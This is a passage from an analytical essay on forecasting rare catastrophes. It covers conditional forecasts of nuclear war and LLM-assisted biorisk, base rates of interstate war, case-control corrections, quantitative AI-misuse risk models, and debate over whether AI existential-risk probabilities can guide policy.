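The same critic thought the slow scenario was already close to human-level AI. If so, the five-fold ratio compares very fast progress with fairly fast progress, and the ratio might be larger if the comparison were with AI that hardly improved.

### Epidemics and language models

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk is the clearest example of the same people giving both absolute and comparative forecasts. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models had several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The risk ratio is 5, and the risk difference is 1.2 percentage points a year. At a constant rate, that would mean one such epidemic every 67 years instead of every 333 years.

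In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants also forecast the risk under various safeguards. Comparing that forecast with the baseline risk and the increased risk shows what share of the increase a safeguard removes. For example, if the risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, a safeguard that brought it down to 0.6% would remove 0.9 of the 1.2 added percentage points, or three quarters.

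If language models match expert virologists, AI is probably also better at many other things, including designing vaccines and spotting outbreaks. Forecasters who took this into account were estimating the combined effect of all these improvements. A company therefore can't determine how much one model's virology skills add to the risk directly from the five-fold ratio.

A randomised trial later tested part of the forecasters' reasoning. Active Site ran the trial to find out whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills, and asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the result. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates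 of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028.

Forecasters also expected the risk of an outbreak to double if a future trial found a five-fold improvement from language models. This would make sense if a quarter of the original risk came from people whom the models would help that much. Their contribution would grow from 0.25 to 1.25, raising the total from 1 to 2. Forecasters may instead have thought that success in a supervised laboratory is a poor guide to success with a weapon. Either way, a trial result is a better condition than most, because researchers can repeat the trial and check whether the condition holds.

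### Nuclear war: similar ratios, different levels

The most detailed paired forecasts about war come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risks. The researchers asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years.

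The median was 5% for experts, 1% for superforecasters and 10% for a separate sample of 401 members of the public. Experts and superforecasters then gave the probability of various events by 2030, and the probability of nuclear catastrophe if each event occurred and if it did not. Each conflict in the table, apart from an invasion of Taiwan, involves more than 500 deaths in a year.

| Event by 2030 | Experts' chance of the event | Experts' multiple of their overall forecast | Superforecasters' multiple | Experts' risk ratio against no event (calculated) |
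|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between Russia and the US | 5% | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Conflict between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 3 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Conflict between North Korea and the US | 4% | 1.7 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 1 | 1.6 |

The groups agree more on multiples than on overall forecasts. Their overall forecasts differ by a factor of five, while their multiples mostly differ by a factor of less than 1.5. Individuals agree much less. For a Russian-American conflict, the middle half of the experts gave multiples between 1.5 and 11.8, a nearly eight-fold spread, compared with an 18-fold spread in their overall forecasts (1% to 18.5%). For a deliberate nuclear detonation, the multiples ran from 1.5 to 31.3, a 21-fold spread, which is slightly wider than the spread in overall forecasts.

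The baseline matters here too. The study's multiples compare the risk given an event with the person's overall forecast, which already allows for the event. If the overall forecast is p, the event's probability is e and the multiple is k, then the risk if the event does not occur is p(1 − ke)/(1 − e), and the risk ratio against no event is

k(1 − e)/(1 − ke)

The last column of the table shows the result of applying this formula to the experts' medians. The correction is small for unlikely events and large for likely ones, and it moves an invasion of Taiwan from third place to first. The new order isn't reliable, because different experts answered the questions about different regions and medians don't combine exactly. But the original order isn't a reliable guide to which event matters most either.

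Agreement on ratios does not produce agreement on what a policy is worth. The median expert thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would cut the risk of catastrophe by 50%, and the median superforecaster thought 42%. In absolute terms the median reductions were 2 percentage points and 0.3. For the communications network alone, they were 0.85 and 0.1. Experts thought that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of such a network from 15% to 25%, and superforecasters thought from 10% to 18%. Multiplying through, the money would buy a reduction of about 0.085 percentage points on the experts' figures and 0.008 on the superforecasters'. (The study warns against estimating cost-effectiveness from its results, partly because a nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people.)

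The forecasters sometimes disagreed even about whether an event would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. About half of the experts thought that an accidental nuclear explosion would make a later catastrophe more likely. Roughly 15% of participants thought it would make one less likely, because it would frighten governments into taking more care.

### When a comparison comes from the model

In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2025) used paired conditional forecasts to study the risk of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China. Twenty experts and forecasters put the chance of one by 2030 at 1.3%. Their forecasts implied a 3.4% chance if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific and 1.1% if it didn't. Hu, Kamel and Story call deployment "the single most consequential risk amplifier" and warn readers to treat the probabilities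 as measures of relative influence, not as standalone estimates.

This warning gives the comparison more credit than it deserves. The participants first voted for deployment as the most important risk. The researchers then built a model in which every other event, including a war over Taiwan, affects the chance of a nuclear exchange only by making deployment more or less likely. No event in the model can therefore raise the risk above 3.4%. If China takes control of Taiwan by force, the model puts deployment at 38% and the risk at

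0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1% = 2.0%

In reality such a war could lead to a nuclear exchange without any American deployment, and many people would expect the war to be a greater danger than the deployment. The United States would also be most likely to deploy nuclear weapons in a crisis, so some of the gap between 1.1% and 3.4% may be due to the crisis itself. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only one route to war. They still recommend mutual pledges not to deploy, but the case for those pledges depends on what deployment itself would cause.

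The figures are also too imprecise to give a precise chance of deployment. An overall risk of 1.3%, with a risk of 3.4% if deployment happens and 1.1% if it doesn't, implies an 8.7% chance of deployment, whereas the model's own estimates run from about 4% to 6%. The difference may be due to rounding. If each risk figure can be off by up to 0.05 percentage points, the implied chance could be anywhere from about 4% to 13%.

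### Carnegie's escalation workshops

The paired studies suggest that people agree more easily on ratios, but three workshops the Carnegie Endowment held in 2024 suggest that this depends on the comparison. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, gave 36 experts and forecasters hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. There were four crises for each rival, all set in 2029 and starting with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the probability that each crisis would climb from one step to the next: a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American use of one, and an attack on a US state. They could also give probabilities for skipping steps.

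The estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. In one Chinese scenario, the highest and lowest estimates for a nuclear attack on a US state were twenty orders of magnitude apart. Some of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. If one person gives each step a 10% chance and another gives each 1%, they differ by a factor of ten at each step and 100,000 overall. People often break forecasts into stages to avoid relying on vague intuitions, but with this many stages, a moderate disagreement can look extreme.

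Kwong and colleagues had hoped to learn whether crises with North Korea are more dangerous than those with China or Russia, and whether crises with internal causes are more dangerous than others. None of these comparisons came close to statistical significance. Different people attended each workshop, so comparing countries meant comparing different groups' probability estimates, a design the researchers regret. Comparing causes might still be possible, because every participant judged four crises. If one participant gave two crises probabilities of 0.001% and 0.003%, and another gave them 1% and 3%, they would agree that the second crisis was three times as dangerous. Pooling the absolute estimates could easily obscure this agreement.

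Participants agreed more about other comparisons. In about two thirds of cases, their figures implied that a crisis was more likely to stop at the adversary's first regional use of a nuclear weapon than at American use, and least likely to reach an attack on a US state. The workshops also produced similar rankings of the steps where risk reduction would help most. The researchers ranked each step by how much a 1% cut in its probability would reduce the chance of an attack on a US state, which in effect measures the share of that risk passing through the step. If a participant thinks escalation must go one step at a time, all the risk passes through every step, so every step scores the same whatever the probabilities. Some of the agreement therefore comes from how the researchers set up the exercise, as they partly acknowledge. The more useful finding is probably that participants' figures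 implied a 40% to 45% chance that a nuclear alert, if it came, would come before the hundred extra deaths.

Some participants didn't know what a conditional probability was when they arrived, and a few still struggled after an explanation and practice. Kwong and colleagues asked for the chance of escalation during the crisis, however long it lasted. Nuclear specialists expected a quick war and said a one-year limit would hardly have changed their answers, while forecasters expected events to move more slowly and said the limit would have lowered theirs.

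### The wording of the question

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of respondents. Williams and colleagues' nuclear survey lists earlier polls of experts, which imply very different annual risks:

| Survey | Event | Median | Equivalent annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
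| 12 domain experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2030 | 1% | 0.11% |

The second annual figure is twenty times the third. Most of that gap must come from the questions covering different events, since a single bomb would count for one but not the other. The dates and the experts also differ. These polls therefore can't show that the danger fell between 2005 and 2022.

Surveys about a "world war" leave more of the definition to the respondent. The Atlantic Council, for example, has asked strategists whether they expect another one within ten years. Without a minimum number of deaths or a list of the countries that must take part, one person may picture a war over Taiwan that draws in a few allies, and another a war on the scale of World War II. The yes-or-no format is also a problem, because the share of people who say yes is not a probability. If every strategist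 put the chance of a world war at 40%, all of them could reasonably say no, and at 60% they could all say yes. Polls by YouGov and Statista have the same weakness. The share of American adults who called a nuclear war within ten years "very likely" or "fairly likely" rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% two years later, but this doesn't mean that anyone's estimate doubled.

Words for probability are also easy to misread. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs gave the plan a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as encouraging. In a 2018 survey, readers' interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%.

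Tight wording has drawbacks too. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models two days after the survey closed. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, though many forecasters would surely have called it a restriction if asked in conversation.

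Forecasters can also be asked about a single scenario, with no comparison. MIT's survey of 272 experts, which *Prioritizing Risks from AI* also describes, asked about catastrophic outcomes (more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion) if "business as usual" continues. Its estimates apply only to that future, so on their own they don't show how much safer another course would be or how likely the world is to change course.

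### Very small probabilities

People have little practice at telling 0.1% from 0.01%, and a ratio is most sensitive to this kind of error. The LEAP experts' medians for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. If they had rounded every answer up to a whole percentage, both medians would be 1%, the ratio would fall from 12.5 to 1, and the risk difference would fall from 0.92 percentage points to zero. Two experts in the nuclear survey gave catastrophe a probability of zero. Their ratios are undefined, so the researchers had to leave them out of the results on relative risk.

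Even good forecasters can disagree widely about small probabilities. In March 2022, eight people with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. Kwong and colleagues report that the answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, almost seven orders of magnitude. When probabilities are this small, how a researcher combines the answers can matter more than any single forecast. The ordinary average of 0.1%, 1% and 10% is 3.7%, while the median and the geometric mean are both 1%. Hu and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it limits the influence of extreme answers. It preserves ratios, as the three-expert example showed, but the sum that led to 3.2% no longer holds. Ordinary averages preserve that sum if everyone gives the condition the same probability, but they don't preserve ratios, and no simple average preserves both.

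Kwong and colleagues want forecasters to round estimates of nuclear use to one significant figure, or even to the nearest power of ten, and to publish the range of individual answers. Rounding would reflect the uncertainty in the levels, but it would hide many differences between them. Rounded to one significant figure, the American-Chinese estimates of 1.1%, 1.3% and 3.4% become 1%, 1% and 3%, and the difference between the overall risk and the risk without deployment disappears. It seems better to calculate each forecaster's ratio from the unrounded estimates, then round the levels for publication.

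### Remedies

A person's overall forecast has to lie between their two conditional forecasts. In the nuclear survey, the researchers dropped answers that broke this rule or contradicted the person's written explanation. This removed fewer than 5% of forecasts, but 50 of the 151 participants had at least one dropped. The check shows that most careful people can give consistent answers, though those answers may still be wrong. An online form that flagged conflicts immediately would let people fix them.

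The same researchers tried a more ambitious remedy for conditions that carry information about other things. In the first part of the survey, they let participants take account of whatever an event would reveal. In the second part, about policies, they asked for causal effects only. If Russia and the United States signed an arms control treaty, for example, participants were to count the effect of having fewer weapons and ignore what the treaty implied about relations between the two countries. Policymakers need to know the causal effect, but it is unclear whether people can separate it from what the event reveals, because the researchers didn't ask about the same event in both forms. Doing so would be easy, and a large gap between the answers would at least show that forecasters understood the difference.

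Sharing information seems to reduce disagreement. In the follow-up to the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasts of biological risk converged into a much narrower range once people had seen the trial's result and each other's estimates. But participants saw both at the same time, so they may have converged because of the evidence or only because they didn't want to stand out. Kwong and colleagues kept participants from announcing their figures to avoid such social pressure, and warn that agreement due to it would be illusory. Hu and colleagues kept their participants anonymous. A researcher could separate the two influences by showing the trial result to everyone and the other forecasts to a randomly chosen half.

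None of this has closed the widest gaps. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI to examine each other's reasons. The two camps' forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160, compared with a factor of five between nuclear experts and superforecasters. Researchers also can't wait until 2045 or 2100 to see who was right, so participants in the nuclear survey predicted the experts' median answers as a stand-in for accuracy. The third of the experts who were worst at predicting the median forecast of catastrophe had given much higher forecasts themselves, with a median of 25%. They may still have judged the danger correctly, since this test measured only how well they predicted their colleagues' answers.

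## Turning a comparison into a probability

The nuclear experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of five about the chance of a catastrophe, but by much less about how far a Russian-American conflict would raise it. This suggests taking the comparison from forecasters or theory and the level from somewhere else, such as the record of past wars. If p₀ is the probability in the baseline, the probability in the other situation is

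p₁ = p₀ × risk ratio

If the chance of war is 2% in the baseline scenario, a risk ratio of 1.5 implies a 3% chance in the comparison scenario. This holds only if both numbers use the same baseline, definition of war and time period.

The risk ratio and the baseline probability must concern the same event and cover the same period. A ratio for nuclear catastrophe, for example, may not apply to war in general. To see why the period matters, suppose something raises the annual chance of a war from 1% to 4%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one war rises from about 39.5% to 87%, so the risk ratio is only 2.2. Multiplying the 50-year baseline by four would give a probability of 158%.

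The ratio must also hold at the base rate in question. An odds ratio multiplies the odds, so it has to be converted:

p₁ = OR × p₀ / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

An odds ratio of 4 raises a probability from 1% to 3.9%, which is almost the same as multiplying it by four, but it only about doubles a baseline of 30%, to 63%.

### Separating the comparison from the level

Political scientists who study war have a practical reason to treat the comparison and the absolute probability separately. Almost every pair of countries is at peace in almost every year, so a complete dataset consists mostly of peaceful cases. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) recommended keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases, as epidemiologists do with rare diseases.

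Suppose a researcher observes 10,000 pairs of states for a year. Of these, 2,000 have a risk factor, such as a disputed border, and 10 of those go to war. Another 10 go to war among the 8,000 pairs without it. The researcher then keeps all 20 pairs that went to war and 1% of the peaceful pairs.

| | Wars | Peaceful pairs | Chance of war | Peaceful pairs kept | Apparent chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
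| Exposed to the risk factor | 10 | 1,990 | 0.5% | 20 | 33% |
| Not exposed | 10 | 7,990 | 0.125% | 80 | 11% |
| Risk ratio | | | 4.0 | | 3.0 |
| Odds ratio | | | 4.0 | | 4.0 |

The sample gives the right odds ratio but probabilities of war that are far too high. Discarding 99% of the peaceful pairs multiplies the odds of war by 100 in both groups, and this factor cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's. The risk ratio is distorted because war is no longer rare in the sample.

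To restore the level, the researcher needs the true share of pairs that go to war, τ, from outside the sample. If the share in the sample is ȳ, the correction is to divide the sample odds by

[(1 − τ)/τ] × [ȳ/(1 − ȳ)]

Here τ is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%, and ȳ is 20 in 120, or 16.7%, so the divisor is about 100. The exposed pairs' odds fall from 0.5 to 0.005, which brings their chance of war back to 0.5%. If the researcher wrongly believed that τ was 2%, the same sample would give 4.9% for exposed pairs and 1.3% for the rest. The odds ratio would still be 4, and the researcher could not detect the mistake from the sample.

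In logistic regression, the correction changes the constant term, which sets the level, but not the coefficients, which express the comparisons. Researchers can instead give each peaceful pair in the sample more weight. King and Zeng generally prefer this method when the base rate is available, because it works better if the model is wrongly specified. Both methods require random selection within each group. If the researcher chose only friendly neighbours as the peaceful cases, the odds ratio would be wrong as well as the probability.

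Even with the true base rate, it is easy to apply the risk ratio to the wrong number. The 0.2% is an average over exposed and unexposed pairs, so multiplying it by four gives 0.8%, which overstates the exposed pairs' risk of 0.5%. The correct number to multiply is the risk for unexposed pairs. If a share e of pairs is exposed, that risk is the average divided by (1 − e + e × risk ratio), which here is 0.2%/1.6, or 0.125%. Forecasters of AI and war could make this mistake by applying the full effect of AI to a recent rate of conflict that already includes some of that effect.

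*A Bayesian Forecasting Model of International Conflict* (Williford and Atkinson, 2020) shows that, without the correction, a model can rank cases well but predict far too many disputes. Williford and Atkinson trained a model on equal numbers of disputes and peaceful cases from the Americas up to 1989, then tested it on 3,900 later cases, each a pair of states in one year. A randomly chosen case with a dispute had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen peaceful one, but only 27 of the 352 disputes the model predicted occurred.

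Williford and Atkinson call false alarms their model's most serious problem, though they prefer too many false alarms to missed disputes. Much of the problem comes from treating a score of 50% as a 50% chance. Only 33 of the 3,900 cases (0.85%) involved a new dispute. With that base rate, the correction turns a score of 50% into a probability of 0.85%, and a score of 90% into about 7%. The model is still useful for comparing cases, since disputes were about nine times as common among the flagged cases as among all cases.

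Logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even when the dataset is complete. King and Zeng give a rough formula for the error in the constant term in a simple case. By their formula, the estimated odds are about 2% too low with 20 wars among 10,000 pairs, and about 22% too low with two wars among 1,000 pairs. The error depends far more on the number of wars than on the number of peaceful pairs, so adding thousands of peaceful pairs to a dataset hardly reduces it.

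Ignoring uncertainty also makes the estimates too low. Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 0.1%, but the true risk is equally likely to be three times that or a third of it. The average of 0.3% and 0.033% is 0.17%, and this is the figure to use in an expected-loss calculation.

### Base rates of war

The record of wars between states is long enough to supply several base rates. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses the 95 wars between states that COW lists from 1823 to 2003. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a count of about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years. The last two columns of the table are calculated assuming a constant rate.

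| Event | Record | Chance per year | Chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new war between states | One every 1.91 years, 1823–2003 | 41% | Nearly 100% |
| War with at least 26,625 battle deaths, older rate | One every 6.2 years, 1823–1939 | 15% | 98% |
| The same, newer rate | One every 12.8 years, 1940–2003 | 7.5% | 86% |
| War between great powers | Two per century | 2% | 40% |
| War with as many battle deaths as World War II | 43% chance per century in Clauset's model | 0.56% | 13% |

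The figures range from 0.56% to 41% a year, so the meaning of "AI will double the risk of war" depends on which figure is doubled. Clauset's estimate for the largest wars also depends on a model, because a rate can't be calculated reliably from a single event of that size. He assumes that wars start at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law, in which a war with at least ten times as many deaths is only about 3.4 times as rare. Both assumptions fit the record well, but the record provides little evidence that the second holds for wars larger than any so far.

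A base rate can also mislead if its events are mislabeled. King and Zeng describe 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of states since World War II (0.34%) as "at war". The documentation for Zelig, a statistics package that includes their corrections, calls the same events militarized interstate conflicts, a much broader category than war. Several of the disputes in Williford and Atkinson's test were about fishing rights or maritime boundaries and killed nobody. A forecaster who took 0.34% as the annual chance of war between two states would start with far too high an estimate.

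It is unclear whether a forecast should use the older or the newer rate. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changes, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as quiet as 1940 to 2003. He calculates that the present pattern of relative peace would have to last about another century to show that the underlying risk had fallen. The record therefore can't rule out a constant rate, but it is weak evidence for one, because his test would probably miss even a halving of the risk.

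A forecaster who is unsure which of two base rates applies can use both, weighted by how plausible each is. Suppose the annual risk of great-power war is either 2%, as in earlier centuries, or 0.4%, because nuclear weapons and trade have made such wars rarer. The chance of going roughly 80 years without one, as the world has since World War II, is 20% at the higher rate and 73% at the lower. (This doesn't count the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other.) A forecaster who initially thought the two rates equally plausible should now give the higher one a weight of about 21%. The chance of a great-power war in the next 25 years is then about 16%, compared with 40% at the higher rate alone.

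If the forecaster had started with 80% confidence in the higher rate, the result would be 25%. The 80,000 Hours profile weighs similar considerations less formally and arrives at about one in three before 2050. If rapid AI progress multiplied the annual risk by 1.5, the 25-year risk would rise from 40% to 53% at the higher rate and from 10% to 14% at the lower. In this example, uncertainty about the base rate therefore affects the estimate more than AI does.

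### A war with no precedent

War between AI systems and humanity has never happened, so there is no frequency to multiply. Laplace's rule of succession can still give an estimate. It starts by treating every annual risk from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After n years without the event, it gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next year.

| Start of the count | Years without a war | Next year | Next ten years |
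|---|---|---|---|
| 1946, around the time of the first electronic computers | 80 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop gave AI its name | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2016, during the rise of deep learning | 10 | 8.3% | 48% |
| When AI systems become about as powerful as people | 0 | 50% | 91% |

The answer depends on the starting date. Goldstein's paper is about systems of roughly human power, so the last row fits it best. No computer could have fought a war in 1960, so the absence of such a war then is not evidence about these systems. But the 50% in the last row is only the rule's starting assumption.

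Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* generalises the rule to forecast when AI will match human abilities, letting the forecaster choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is f, and the forecaster gives it the same weight as in Laplace's rule, the chance after n years without the event is 1/(1/f + n). If f is one in 1,000, this gives 0.099% after 10 years and 0.093% after 80. The starting date no longer matters much, but the result depends almost entirely on the forecaster's initial guess.

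The method also treats each year as a trial with the same chance of the event occurring, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report. This assumption fits war with AI systems poorly, because such a war should become more or less likely as the systems' abilities change. Several peaceful years with weak systems would therefore be weak evidence that war with strong ones is unlikely.

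Another option is to borrow a base rate from wars between states, in line with Goldstein's comparison. About 200 states make 19,900 pairs, so if each war involves two states, one new war every 1.91 years gives each pair about a 0.0026% chance of war per year. The rate for great-power war is 2% per year. If war between AI systems and humanity were ten times as likely as the borrowed rate, the annual chance would be 0.026% using the rate for pairs of states and 20% using the great-power rate. Great powers are probably the better comparison, because they have the means to fight and something to fight about. However, the 2% covers all the great powers together, and choosing them already assumes that AI systems and humanity would be serious rivals.

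For an unknown base rate, King and Zeng mention the more cautious approach of giving a range and reporting the resulting range of probabilities. With an odds ratio of 4 and a base rate between 0.01% and 10%, the probability lies between 0.04% and 31%. This range is too wide for most purposes, but it shows the uncertainty that choosing a starting date would hide.

### From laboratory skills to catastrophes

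AI misuse has no long record of catastrophes either, but experiments can measure part of the process that would lead to one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the laboratory trial whose result the Forecasting Research Institute had asked people to predict. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

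Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, but with nine successes in total, its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The forecasters had expected 27% with models and 12% without. They overestimated both rates, but their ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval, so the trial doesn't rule it out.

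Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate calls for some caution. But people with models also did better on four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

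The same pooled model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for completing all three central tasks. Compounding the 1.4 over the three tasks would wrongly suggest that the models nearly triple the chance of finishing. Presumably the few people who manage the hardest task tend to manage the others too, so help with the easier tasks adds little.

Forecasting the number of catastrophes requires much more than a ratio for laboratory success. The table gives invented values for the other inputs.

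| Quantity | Invented value | Did the trial measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| People who attempt an attack each year | 20 | No |
| Share who obtain a laboratory and materials undetected | 10% | No, the trial supplied both |
| Share of those who complete the laboratory work | 5% | Partly, for simplified and separate tasks |
| Share of those who carry out a release that works | 10% | No |
| Share of such releases that kill over 100,000 people | 5% | No |

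Multiplying the five values gives 0.0005 catastrophes a year, or one every 2,000 years. If AI multiplies laboratory success by 1.42 and changes nothing else, the rate becomes 0.00071, or one every 1,400 years.

The ratio may not apply to real attacks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case, because later models, specialised biology tools and more practised users could all do better. Two fifths of the participants with models never uploaded an image to them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might use the models more skilfully than the participants, who were students paid by the hour. On the other hand, participants didn't have to find equipment, avoid the police or join the separate steps into one project.

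### How errors multiply

Suppose we are 95% confident that each of the four values the trial didn't measure is within a factor of three of the truth. If all four were three times too low, the true rate would be 81 times the estimate. But independent errors partly cancel, so a reasonable 95% range is a factor of about 3^√4, or 9, in each direction. Uncertainty in the trial's figure of 1.42 widens this to about 9.8. The forecast then ranges from one catastrophe every 140 years to one every 14,000 years.

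A perfect trial would narrow the factor only from 9.8 to 9, so for an absolute forecast the money would be better spent finding out how many people attempt such attacks. The comparison is much less uncertain. If AI affects only the laboratory work, the other values cancel, and the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it stays between 0.74 and 2.62.

Researchers have begun to build such chains with evidence at each link, whereas the models of Kempkey and colleagues mostly give the direction of an effect without a size that could be multiplied. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a particular attack scenario and estimates the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that each necessary tactic succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The first estimates assume that attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how each value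 would change if an AI system reached a given score on a benchmark, giving ranges instead of single figures. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value from each range and combines them to produce a distribution for the total risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks, using scores on the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench as indicators of AI ability. It reports the proportional increase in expected harm separately from the uncertainty about total risk, and it breaks that uncertainty down by factor. This is sensible because a reader can accept the comparison while doubting the total. Some of the estimates come from language models standing in for experts. This saves time, but the models and experts could agree and still be wrong about real attacks.

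The cyber model represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables affect the probabilities of others. This matters because the steps in a scenario are rarely independent. Suppose an attack needs two tactics, and each works against half of all targets. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of success. But if each tactic works 90% of the time against the weakly defended half of targets and 10% of the time against the well-defended half, the chance is actually 41%.

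*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for setting limits on AI risk, partly because analysts can update the experts' initial guesses as real observations arrive. The paper describes the method as underexplored in this field and says a useful network will probably need many variables. Cybercrime suits the method because attacks happen every day. Updating will help much less with the last link, the probability that a successful attack leads to a catastrophe. There are hardly any observations of this, so the experts' initial guess will change little.

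### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three sources for such an estimate. The first is past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of many similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no similar cases. The second is a well-tested theory, which can replace past cases for some events, but no such theory of AI catastrophe exists. The third is personal judgment, and they see no reason for a government to defer to it when restricting what people may do. They point out that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for evidence before acting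 on the number.

Their argument is strongest against a single figure for extinction. It applies less to great-power war, which has a historical record, although people disagree about how to use it. AI-assisted cybercrime is in between, because forecasters have data on the early steps in the causal chain but must rely on judgment for the last.

One reply is that governments have to use a probability even if they don't state it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.1%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. Stating a number with a range at least allows others to criticise it.

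This shows that a number is implied, but not that an expert's estimate improves on it. Cappelen and colleagues defend their estimate, which multiplies the chances that each main way of surviving powerful AI fails. If there are four ways, and each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has an 80% chance of failing, the risk is 41%. Responding to a critic, Leonard Dung, they agree to add another way, in which well-behaved AI systems restrain dangerous ones. If that gave humanity a 30% chance of surviving when the other four ways had failed, the 41% risk would fall to 29%.

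They compare their method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing what might keep him away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. We know from going to many parties that few people miss them for reasons nobody could have listed. Nobody has lived through the arrival of powerful AI, so the analogy assumes the kind of experience that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. The result is also an upper bound only if the estimates for the listed cases are right. If each way of surviving fails 90% of the time instead of 80%, the risk is 66%, above the supposed limit of 41%.

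Cappelen and colleagues add that their figures agree with surveys of the AI industry. This agreement is weak support, because the people surveyed face the same lack of evidence and have probably read many of the same arguments.

The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A stated range can help identify such measures. In the example, if all reasonable estimates lie between 0.5% and 20%, the $10 billion rule is worth its cost at every estimate in the range, so nobody needs to settle on one figure. A $1 trillion rule with the same effect would be worth its cost only if the risk were above 10%, so the range wouldn't settle whether to adopt it.

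For a war between AI systems and humanity, the borrowed base rates ranged from 0.026% to 20% a year, and even those figures depended on an invented ratio of ten. A range that wide would leave it unclear whether to take any but the cheapest precautions.

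## Scoring and testing forecasts of rare events

The highest and lowest of the borrowed base rates for a war with AI systems differ by a factor of nearly 800, so observers could tell them apart fairly soon. If the annual risk were 20%, the chance of 20 years without such a war would be only about 1%. Forecasts that are closer together, such as 1% and 2%, take far longer to tell apart.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

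Researchers usually grade probabilities with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect the best score if they state what they really believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives war a 2% chance scores 0.0004 if there is no war and 0.9604 if there is one. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

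p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

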